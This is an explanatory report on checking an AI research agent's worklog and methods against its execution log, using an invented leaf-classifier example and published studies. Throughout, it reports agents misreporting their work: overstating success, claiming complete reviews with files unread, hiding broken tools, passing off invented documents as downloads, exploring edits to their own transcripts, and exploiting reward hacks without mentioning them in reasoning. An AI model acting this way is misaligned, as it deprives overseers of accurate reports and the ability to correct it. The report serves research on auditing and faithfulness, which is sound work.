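# How far an AI agent's worklog and stated methods can be trusted as an account of its scientific results

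## What an agent's discovery claim rests on

An AI research agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program that generates text, chooses and carries out the steps of a scientific investigation. It can search the literature, write code, run experiments, read the results and write a report or paper on what it found. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent if it completes at least one stage of research while deciding its own next steps. A language model that a person prompts for every step does not qualify.

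*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described what was then the first system to go from a topic to a finished machine learning paper, for less than $15 a paper. A year later, in *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers by its successor to a conference workshop, and reviewers scored one highly enough that the workshop would have accepted it from a human. In *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) found that agents mainly run simulations and other computations and seldom do laboratory experiments. This makes their work easier to check, since a computation can leave a nearly complete record.

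Ding and colleagues point out that a system can produce a manuscript without having discovered anything. The comparison may be weak, the run may be unrepeatable, or the result may be merely the best of many attempts. Readers of the finished paper did not watch the work, so they have to rely on the records to tell whether there was a discovery.

### How the agent works

A language model produces only text, so ordinary software around it has to run the experiments. When the text contains a request in an agreed format (a tool call), the software executes the request, captures the output and adds it to the text that the model receives next. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this cycle of reasoning, action and observation, and *SemaClaw* (2026) still describes agents in the same terms. Each output informs the model's next step, so a surprising result can change the agent's course without anyone stepping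 in. The cycle ends when the model writes a final report instead of another tool call, or when the time or money runs out.

In an invented example, a plant laboratory has a classifier, a program that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased, and it gets 84.0% of 1,000 test photographs right. The laboratory asks an agent to improve it. The agent tries a larger network, which scores 84.3%. Its next attempt crashes for lack of memory. The agent then writes that disease changes the surface of a leaf, so a filter that brings out texture might help. It edits the training script with one tool call and runs it with another. Forty minutes later, the script outputs "accuracy 0.881". The agent notes the score, stops, and writes a report stating that a texture filter raises accuracy from 84.0% to 88.1%.

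The AI Scientist plans a list of experiments and runs them in order, retrying a failed experiment up to four times. It revises the plan after each result, for up to five rounds. Its successor runs several experiments at a time and organizes them as a tree. It marks failed experiments as buggy, and a language model picks the best of the rest as the starting point for the next stage.

### The records and their authors

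By the time the leaf report exists, the agent and the software around it have left six kinds of record.

| Record | Who or what writes it | When | In the leaf example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The software around the agent | As each event happens | The edit to the script, the command that ran it, the crash, the line "accuracy 0.881" |
| Reasoning trace | The model | Before each action or answer | The passage about disease and leaf surfaces |
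| Reasoning summary | The model provider's software | After the reasoning it shortens | A sentence on trying a texture filter |
| Worklog | The agent | After each attempt, or at the end | "Attempt 3: texture filter, 88.1%, best so far" |
| Stated method | The agent, or another model in the same system | After the experiments | A paragraph in the report on how the filter works |
| Artifacts | The agent writes the code; the code, when it runs, writes the result files | Throughout | The training script, its settings, a file of 1,000 predictions |

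The execution log differs from the other records because the agent does not write it. But the agent does write the scripts whose output the log records. If a script prints "accuracy 0.881" after computing accuracy wrongly, the log will faithfully record the wrong number.

Logs are also hard to use. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a log of every model call and tool call is necessary but not enough. In their hypothetical example, an agent reports a 4.2-point gain in accuracy when the experiment shows a smaller gain or none. The claim is in one piece of model output, the path to the evidence file is in another, and an ordinary log doesn't connect the claim to the evidence. A reader would have to search hundreds of events by hand to find the mismatch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*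 (2026) adds that existing tools mostly record what ran and are less explicit about why a decision was made and who was responsible for it.

People read the worklog because it is much easier to read. In The AI Scientist, the agent received the results of each experiment with an instruction to take notes "in the style of an experimental journal". A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a similar setup for long-running software agents, with a progress file, a list of features marked as passing or failing their tests, and a version history of the code. An agent usually has the recent outputs in view when it writes such notes, but it is still generating an account, which can be wrong.

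The stated method is a further step away from what the agent did. The AI Scientist wrote its papers from the notes and figures, so anything the notes left out could be missing from the paper or filled in with a guess. Lu and colleagues read one of the papers closely and found that it named the wrong GPU model. The agent had no way of knowing which one it had run on. In the successor system, the model that writes up the experiments need not be the one that ran them. The newsletter codepointer examined the system's code in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* and found that by default Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the experiments, o3-mini writes the plotting script and o1-preview writes the paper.

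Caveats can also be lost before the final report. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a coding agent whose report dropped a warning that the agent had used the same validation set, the data it kept aside for comparing versions, both to choose its model and to compute the model's final score. Someone who read only the report would have thought the score came from an independent test.

*ReAct* defined the reasoning trace as text that has no effect on the outside world. The model can write that it will check the test photographs for duplicates, but no check happens until it issues a tool call. The loop also doesn't guarantee that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the factors that produced the output. The trace is still what readers are most tempted to trust, because it looks like a direct view of the agent's thinking.

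Outsiders often can't read a model's raw reasoning trace. Anthropic states in its developer documentation, *Thinking*, that its interface never returns the raw trace. Customers get a summary written by a different model, and on the newer Claude models they get no text unless they ask for it. OpenAI also tells developers that its reasoning tokens are not visible through its interface. So a passage headed "reasoning" in a published transcript may well be one model's summary of another model's text.

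### Three questions about one claim

The leaf report states that the new classifier recognises diseased leaves better than the old one, and attributes the improvement to the texture filter. This raises three separate questions: whether the work happened as reported, what produced the result, and whether the result is true. A report can easily be right about one and wrong about another, but a good paper is right about all three, so readers get used to treating them as one question.

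Suppose the report matches the execution log in every detail and the improvement holds up on new photographs. In the edit that added the filter, the agent also raised the number of passes through the training photographs from 10 to 30, and it listed both changes. Someone at the laboratory then switches the filter off, keeps the 30 passes and gets 88.0%. The agent did the work it reported and the improvement is real, but the filter contributed almost nothing to it.

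An agent can do what it reports, name the right cause of a gain, and still have a false result. In another version of the story, the extra passes make no difference and the score falls back to 84.0% without the filter, so the filter did produce the gain. But one grower had photographed most of the diseased leaves on grey cardboard, in both the training and test photographs, and the filter picks up the grain of the cardboard. On leaves from anywhere else, the new classifier is no better than the old one.

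Or suppose the agent wrote that it had trained the final version five times and averaged the scores, but the execution log contains only one training run. A second laboratory then trains the classifier with and without the filter on its own photographs and finds that the filter helps by about four points. The agent's result and explanation were true, even though it did not do the work as reported.

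Each question therefore needs its own evidence. Comparing the report with the execution log and the files can settle whether the work happened. Finding the cause takes an experiment, usually an ablation, in which someone removes one component and reruns the rest. Checking whether the result is true requires testing it on leaves the agent never saw, since even a complete log of the cardboard run would have shown nothing wrong.

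Published cases split in the same way. The AI Scientist paper that named the wrong graphics processor was about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The agent had given its network two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, and it credited the improvement to this division. Lu and colleagues found that the numbers in the main table matched the experimental logs exactly, but they doubted the explanation. Because of a coding error, the detail branch was not actually processing an enlarged version of the input, and they suspected that the network had improved because its two branches were free to specialise in any way.

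Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, found the same gap in their own system, which designed a way for AI agents to store and retrieve notes. An audit tied 47 of 49 claims about the implementation to records showing that the code matched the description. The design also raised the score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391, with 64% less text per query. But ablations were missing for some components, so Wang and colleagues could credit the gain only to the design as a whole. In runs of The AI Scientist-v2, they found a case where the code did not match the proposal. The agent had proposed an addition to an existing model, but the code it ran replaced the model, so it produced a real score for a different experiment.

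### What a methods section is for

Human scientists have never published a record of their thinking either. In a 1964 BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that it is, because a paper presents its conclusions as if they came from neutral observation, when the scientist actually started with a guess and chose the observations in light of it. He did not mean that papers get the facts wrong or misinterpret them. He mocked the standard introduction, results and discussion sections, but called the methods section "OK".

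Medawar exempted the methods section from his criticism because he held that discovery and proof are separate acts. Hypotheses come from guesswork, which has no rules, while testing them is strict and logical. A methods section serves the testing. A second laboratory needs the dose, the temperature and the strain of mouse, but it doesn't need to know what suggested the experiment. An account of the thinking can't make up for a failed repetition, and muddled thinking can still lead to a result that repeats. Similarly, an agent's reasoning trace may look like the record that Medawar found missing, but a laboratory that wants to repeat the leaf experiment needs the script, the settings and the photographs.

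Once research relied on computers, a prose description was no longer enough even to repeat the work. In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) tell a story, combined from two real incidents, of asking a researcher which settings had produced a published figure. The researcher had forgotten the settings, had tried to recreate the figure but got only ugly ones, and had thought it best to keep the paper vague. Following the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, they concluded that an article about computational science "is merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the complete software and the instructions that generated the figures.

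Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992), in *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, put a button in a figure's caption that would recalculate the figure from the data and programs. They remarked that a clerk, rather than an expert, could now judge reproducibility. A clerk who pressed such a button for the leaf classifier would get 88.1% again, with the cardboard still affecting the result.

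Buckheit and Donoho also describe a student who keeps telling a professor that an idea "doesn't work". The idea may be wrong, or the code, or the settings, or the student may be looking at the wrong part of the output, and they cannot find out which by talking. An agent's report that an idea does work leaves the same four possibilities open. The agent's reader could be better placed than the professor, because the whole working environment already exists as files that someone could hand over, but often nobody does. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% with the execution traces or the random seeds, the starting numbers that let a run repeat exactly. Someone who has the code without the seed can train the leaf classifier again, get 87.2%, and not know whether the missing 0.9 points were due to luck, a different setting or a mistake.

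## Comparing the worklog with the recorded run

Whether the work happened as reported is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because it takes no new experiment. The reader obtains the execution log and checks each line of the worklog against it. The leaf agent claimed five training runs, and a reader could have found that there was only one by searching the log's text.

The comparison is worthless if the agent wrote both the worklog and the record of the run. An agent may well leave a file called "experiment_log.txt", but if the agent composed its contents, the file is a second worklog and will tend to repeat the mistakes of the first.

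### What a complete log contains

A complete log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. For experiments on a computer, it contains:

- every run, including runs that crashed, runs that the agent stopped early and runs with disappointing scores
- the exact command that started each run, with its settings
- the full output, including warnings and errors, and the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure
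- the version of each file that the run used, whether code, settings or data
- the start and end time of each run
- the random seeds
- the same entries for every subagent, meaning a further agent to which the main one hands part of the job

File versions matter because an agent's report can describe different code from the code that was scored. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new AI agents or improve existing ones. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 was improving a program that operates a desktop computer. The third revision scored 40 on the practice tasks and later ones scored 20 and 30, so the evaluation software kept the third. The agent's final report described better input handling and safer file writing, but those changes existed only in the fourth revision. In the third, the file in question was byte-for-byte identical to the one the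 agent had started with. A scientific paper could contain the same error if its methods section described the latest version of the code and its results table came from the best-scoring version.

Comparing times can also reveal a false report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repaired a project's release process and reported that the repair was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a batch of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a project. The project had accepted this one more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so the accepted changes did not include it.

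Without the subagents' entries, a reader can wrongly conclude that an agent skipped work it had delegated. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines which files agents opened. Each product stores its subagents' activity differently, so the researchers had to collect those records and merge them with the main log before they could count anything. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs.

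### How gaps arise

Sometimes an agent's own command discards evidence before it reaches the log. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and filtered the output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". This left the summary "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary even when it has found problems, so the log was accurate but didn't show whether the code had passed.

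A worklog can also have gaps because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a research run of several hours can exceed that limit. The software then usually has the model summarise the session so far and continue from the summary without the original text. Developers call this compaction. Suppose the leaf agent's summary records that a larger network gave little gain but omits that the next attempt crashed. The agent is then unlikely to report the crash, because the crash is no longer in the text it receives. After several compactions, the worklog may be based on a summary of earlier summaries.

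The execution log need not have this problem, since the software can save every event to disk before it drops out of the model's context. But a transcript exported at the end may contain only what was still in context, so it is worth checking that the first entry dates from the start of the project.

Failed work is especially likely to leave no log. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, built from logs that developers save with their code. If a developer abandons the work, its log may never reach the collection, so failed sessions are probably underrepresented. A research group that publishes only the log of its final, successful session creates the same gap.

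Even a good log includes only the activity that passed through it. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. They left 56 unclassified because the surviving records did not establish what state the work had been in. In some AgentSWE tasks, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a separate ledger of outcomes and comparing the agent's statements with the files it had set out to change. In one test, the agent reported that a change had taken effect exactly once, but the ledger showed that it had never taken effect on the local machine.

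An agent that can write to its own log might also change it. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had explored altering their own transcripts during an incident that July. The log should therefore be kept where the agent cannot write to it, such as on a separate machine that receives each event as it happens.

### Going through the two records

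The work starts with the worklog. The reader breaks it into statements that the log could confirm or contradict, and looks each one up. "Tried several filters" offers little to look up, while "texture filter, 88.1%" offers a command and a number. Then the reader goes the other way, from the log to the worklog, and looks for events that the agent never mentioned. For a careless version of the leaf agent, the result might look like this:

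| Worklog | Execution log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Attempt 1: larger network, 84.3%" | A training command, with the output "accuracy 0.843" | Supported |
| "Trained the final version five times and averaged the scores" | One training command with the texture filter | Contradicted |
| "Confirmed that no test photograph is also in the training set" | A command that listed the file names in both folders | Not established |
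| No entry | An edit that raised the number of passes from 10 to 30 | Omitted |

The third line is the easiest to accept without scrutiny, because the agent did run a command related to duplicates. But two copies of one photograph can have different names. Yang and colleagues treat a claim like this as a misreport because it goes beyond what the records can support. They don't fault an agent merely for not running a test. If the leaf agent had never looked for duplicates and never mentioned them, its worklog would be accurate, though the experiment would be weaker.

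Checking the worklog's statements can't reveal an edit that the worklog omits. The log is much longer than the worklog, so it helps to extract the commands that started a run, the exit codes that signal failure, and the differences between the first and last versions of each file. This list is usually short enough to compare with the worklog by hand.

A log entry can also be real but describe something other than what the agent claimed. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result in the log came from an older version of the code, which was still running, and the new version had not started. A reader who searched the log for "healthy" would have found an entry that seemed to confirm the report. To confirm a claim, a reader therefore has to check that the version, data and conditions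 match as well as the words.

### How often the report and the log disagree

Most of the measurements come from programming tasks, and they cover agents' final reports more than their worklogs. They are still informative about research, because an agent that runs machine learning experiments spends much of its time writing and running code.

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and compared the 435 work reports in them with the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it. This differs from what "unfaithful" means for a reasoning trace. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The true share could be higher, because they could not resolve some claims but still counted the reports containing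 them in the total.

The other 273 reports, nearly 63%, had no identified unfaithful claims, and another 62 had only one. Someone with a single report and no log would still find it hard to tell whether that report was faithful, because the agents that made unfaithful claims had often done real work and passed real tests, which made their reports look credible.

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues examined the disputed claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected. They sorted 339 of them into four categories and put a few in more than one.

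| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | After a test with a stand-in for the real services, the agent assured the user that a plugin would start without hanging. It hung at once |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence, without a test that isolated it |
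| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported a change to a different part of the interface |

These shares cover only mistakes that users noticed. A wrong explanation of a working program is harder to notice than a plugin that hangs, and can go undetected for years. Faulty explanations, which are among the most damaging mistakes for a scientific claim, may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

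Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives a language model the report, the preceding records and a set of checks based on the four categories. They tested it with GPT-6 Astra on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The detector's macro-F1, which balances missed problems against false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. Some of the detector's alarms were pedantic. It flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a certain file because nobody had checked the folder afterwards, although that command normally creates the file. Yang and colleagues warn that the detector may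 share errors with their own labels, and they recommend it as an aid to human review.

Claims of completeness are easier to test, because the log shows whether the agent opened a file. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every collection of files fit within each model's memory, and the researchers asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if even one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its subagents.

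In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 409 of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

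Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the collections. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial. When the relevant lines had reached the agent, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. So the worst reviews missed defects mostly because the agents had not read the relevant material, and a reader could have found what they skipped by checking the log for a few minutes.

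These rates are not an estimate for agents in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review laborious after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

Some agent products rarely misreport their work on small tasks. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and agent software through six short programming scenarios, three times each, and compared the final message with the agent's command log. He counted a run against the agent if it claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing about them. Most combinations did none of these things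 in 18 runs. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had five runs with one of these problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code had two.

Eighteen runs without a misreport are weak evidence that misreporting is rare, since an agent that misreports one time in ten would produce them about 15% of the time. Still, the reviewing jobs went much worse. Smyth and colleagues also ran the Claude models inside Claude Code, and got misleading reports in well over half of the incomplete reviews. The length and tedium of the job seem to matter at least as much as the product. Research runs tend to be long, so the figures from the reviewing jobs are probably the better guide to them.

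The AgentSWE results suggest that reviewers should first check the reports that claim completion. Of the runs in which agents built a new agent or tried to raise an existing agent's score, 61 ended with a final report. Wang and colleagues compared each report with the agent's actions, its files and the feedback it had received. They did not fault a report that described the work correctly, even if the agent's product later failed on unseen cases. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

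In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. This can easily happen when an agent tests its code, makes one last improvement and then reports the earlier test. Someone with the log can catch it by comparing the times of the last edit and the last run.

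Twenty-one admissions is a small sample. If one admission in ten were false, a sample this size would still contain no false ones about 11% of the time. But it makes sense that admissions would be more reliable than claims of success, because inventing a failure would do little to help an agent produce a finished-looking report. A reader with limited time should use it to check the claims of success.

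### Error, omission and deception

A worklog can mislead because it contains a false statement, omits something the reader needed, or was intended by the agent to create a false impression. Comparing it with the recorded run can establish that a statement is false or that something was omitted, and can show that the model had received the correct information. The comparison cannot by itself establish deception, because the recorded run cannot show why the model wrote what it wrote.

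Yang and colleagues identify false and unsupported statements but do not try to judge intent. Smyth and colleagues also separate false statements from omissions, and they find large differences between models. In its 61 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 36 times and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 54. A reader who checked only the statements in a report would have missed those 54 runs.

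*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers, but its definition doesn't require intent. Guo, Liu and colleagues judge whether the task succeeded twice, first from the final report and then from the execution log. They count a case as upward deception whenever the report indicates success and the log indicates failure, so an honest mistake would also meet the definition.

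Their experiment makes an honest mistake less likely, because they created the failures themselves. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken, or a file was missing or irrelevant. When the file-reading tool did not work, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a file with a similar name was in the same folder. The agents used that other file without mentioning the switch in 53.6% of cases.

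Agents behaved worst when the user asked for a document that did not exist online. In 45% of cases on average, the agent wrote a document itself and saved it as if it were the download. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 often created such files but consistently labelled them, so its rate of passing them off as downloads was zero.

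It is hard to call an invented document a slip. In some runs, the agent gave a specific dose after the log had recorded a line such as "Dose found: None", so the model had the correct information when it produced the false answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and that an error message in the middle of a long task is a weak signal that the model can overlook. They do not conclude that the models intended to deceive anyone. Whichever explanation is right, a reader who sees "Dose found: None" in the log can tell that the dose has no source.

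All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but the announcement describes an omission and gives no evidence about intent. These results show that a newer model can behave better overall but be worse at reporting what went wrong, so a laboratory that has checked one model's worklogs should check again after an upgrade.

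Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for misleading reports, neither of which requires an intent to deceive. If the people or programs grading a model during training see only its final report, they may reward a claim of completeness over an honest admission, and the model learns to make the claim. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them. Finishing the work and reporting that it was finished would then have earned the same reward, and the model could have learned either. OpenAI blamed the false claims of an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

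A reader can check in the log whether the leaf agent trained its classifier five times without knowing why a report might be wrong, but the cause affects what other errors to expect. Random errors would sometimes make the work look worse than it was. If agents learn to produce reports that look successful, most errors will make the work look better, and they won't cancel out over a long worklog. The nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE fit the second pattern. One of them contained a mistake that seemed to make the work look worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and then 22. But in the same report it left out four tasks whose scores had fallen in the version it delivered.

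Users can reduce omissions by changing how they ask for the report. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced omissions in the GPT-6.2 models. When Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal, the rate of concealed failure fell from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. Many of their tasks also required an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a list. When they dropped that requirement, GLM-4.5's rate fell from 87.5% to 52.5%. A worklog template with a field for the score but none for problems could easily lead agents to conceal failures in the same way.

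## How the worklog differs from the model's reasoning

A worklog can match the execution log exactly and still not explain why the agent took those steps. Suppose the leaf agent's worklog lists a larger network and then a texture filter, and the execution log confirms this order. In its reasoning trace, the agent wrote that it chose the filter because disease changes the surface of a leaf. But a minute earlier it had opened the laboratory's old training script, where a former student had left the comment "maybe try texture?" The log shows that the agent read the file, but not whether the comment influenced the choice, and the agent didn't mention the comment in either the worklog or the trace.

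This difference often doesn't matter, since a classifier is just as accurate whoever had the idea for it. But it matters to a reader who wants to know whether the agent tested a hypothesis or followed a suggestion, or whether it left a known problem out of the report. That reader will look to the reasoning trace, so it helps to know how much of what causes a decision appears there.

### From computation to worklog

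A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and the last one gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This arithmetic is the model's internal computation, and it produces everything the agent writes, but nobody can read it directly.

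The reasoning trace contains only what the model wrote before it acted or answered. It leaves out most of the computation, because each pass through the network outputs a single token. It also presents steps in an order that the computation may not have followed, since prose links one step to the next with "so" and "because" even when the network did several things at once. But the trace can also be part of the computation, because the model receives it as input for the next token and can use a number written there in later steps.

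A reasoning summary tends to leave out false starts and doubts and can make the reasoning look tidier than it was. The model that writes the summary has no access to the original model's computation, so it can't restore anything missing from the trace. If the leaf agent had written one line about grey cardboard in twenty pages of reasoning, a five-sentence summary could easily omit it.

The agent writes the worklog after the reasoning it describes, and writes it for a reader. The worklog can include results, which a reasoning trace written before the run could not, but it omits most of the deliberation. The agent may also give a reason that doesn't come from the trace. If compaction has removed the earlier reasoning from the model's input, an agent that writes "chose a texture filter because disease alters the leaf surface" is inferring its reason from the commands it can still see, much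 as a colleague with the same log would.

Accuracy and faithfulness are therefore different properties. A worklog is accurate if it agrees with the log and the files. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. The leaf agent's worklog could be accurate even if its trace left out the student's comment, which may have been the real reason for the filter. The trace could also be faithful and the worklog wrong, if the agent reasoned openly about running the script five times, ran it once, and then reported five runs.

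### How a network adds 36 and 59

Judging whether a model's explanation is faithful requires evidence of what the network did that doesn't come from the explanation itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gathered such evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable network that approximates the original. Its units, called features, often stand for something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

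When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at the same time. The first path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The second path finds only the last digit. The network has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, so a 6 and a 9 activate a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The two paths then combine to give a sum that is near 92 and ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

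The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Children learn this method at school, and it gives 95, but the network didn't use it. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation, in case the model had used a different method there, and found the same features.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which come from people who carry the one. Repeated adjustments to its internal numbers taught it to add by a different method, and nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation will match the method.

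The example applies more to worklogs than to reasoning traces. The model had answered "95" before anyone asked for an explanation, so the explanation can't have contributed to the sum. If the model had written out the carrying first, the written digits would have been part of its input, and the school method might have been a true account of that calculation. Similarly, when an agent explains in its worklog why it chose a method two hours earlier, that explanation can't have contributed to the choice.

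Text that comes before the answer can mislead too. In another test, the researchers asked the same model for five times the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute unaided. When the user mentioned getting 4 by hand, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The features showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. On an easier problem, which involved the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation. The cosine case is more worrying for science, because an agent's context usually indicates which result its user hopes for.

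These findings come from selected examples. The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable network is an imperfect copy of the original model, so they tested their conclusions on the original. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8.

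### The hint experiments

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the network by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models shifted towards A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) edited the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, to see whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended heavily on the task.

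Both studies predate reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user claimed that a professor favoured the answer. In another, the prompt contained the grading code, with the correct option visible in it. In a third, the prompt included a statement that someone had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

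If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the researchers concluded that it had probably used the hint, and they corrected for switches that happen by chance. Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, such as the grading code, the rates were 20% and 29%. Traces that did not mention the hint were longer on average than those that did, and they often contained an elaborate argument for the hinted answer.

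At these rates, a trace that doesn't mention an influence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the student's comment prompted the texture filter, and that an agent would mention such a comment 25% of the time if it had used it and never if it hadn't. In 100 such cases, 50 agents would have used the comment, and about 37 of them wouldn't mention it. Neither would the 50 agents that hadn't used it. A trace that doesn't mention the comment therefore lowers the probability only from 50% to about 43%. Under these assumptions, a trace that does mention it would establish that the agent used it.

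Training on correct answers made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off when the models were acknowledging well under a third of the hints. The researchers then trained models on tasks with a reward hack, a flaw that let the model earn a high score without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to research, where an agent can often raise a score by exploiting a flaw in its own evaluation.

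*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. So the same model can score 39% or 59% depending on the cues and on how the researchers count. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) extended the hint design to more than 9,000 test cases across 11 models and found that they systematically underreported the hints.

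Work from 2026 has moved to open-weight models, whose raw reasoning traces anyone can read. *Lie to Me* (2026) treats faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a divergence between the reasoning text and the final answer in such models. If a model can acknowledge something in its trace but omit it from its answer, an agent can also omit it from its worklog, since it writes both the answer and the worklog for a reader. None of these rates is a safe estimate for the strongest models of late 2026. They can help a reader decide what kind of evidence a trace is, but not how often a particular agent hides something.

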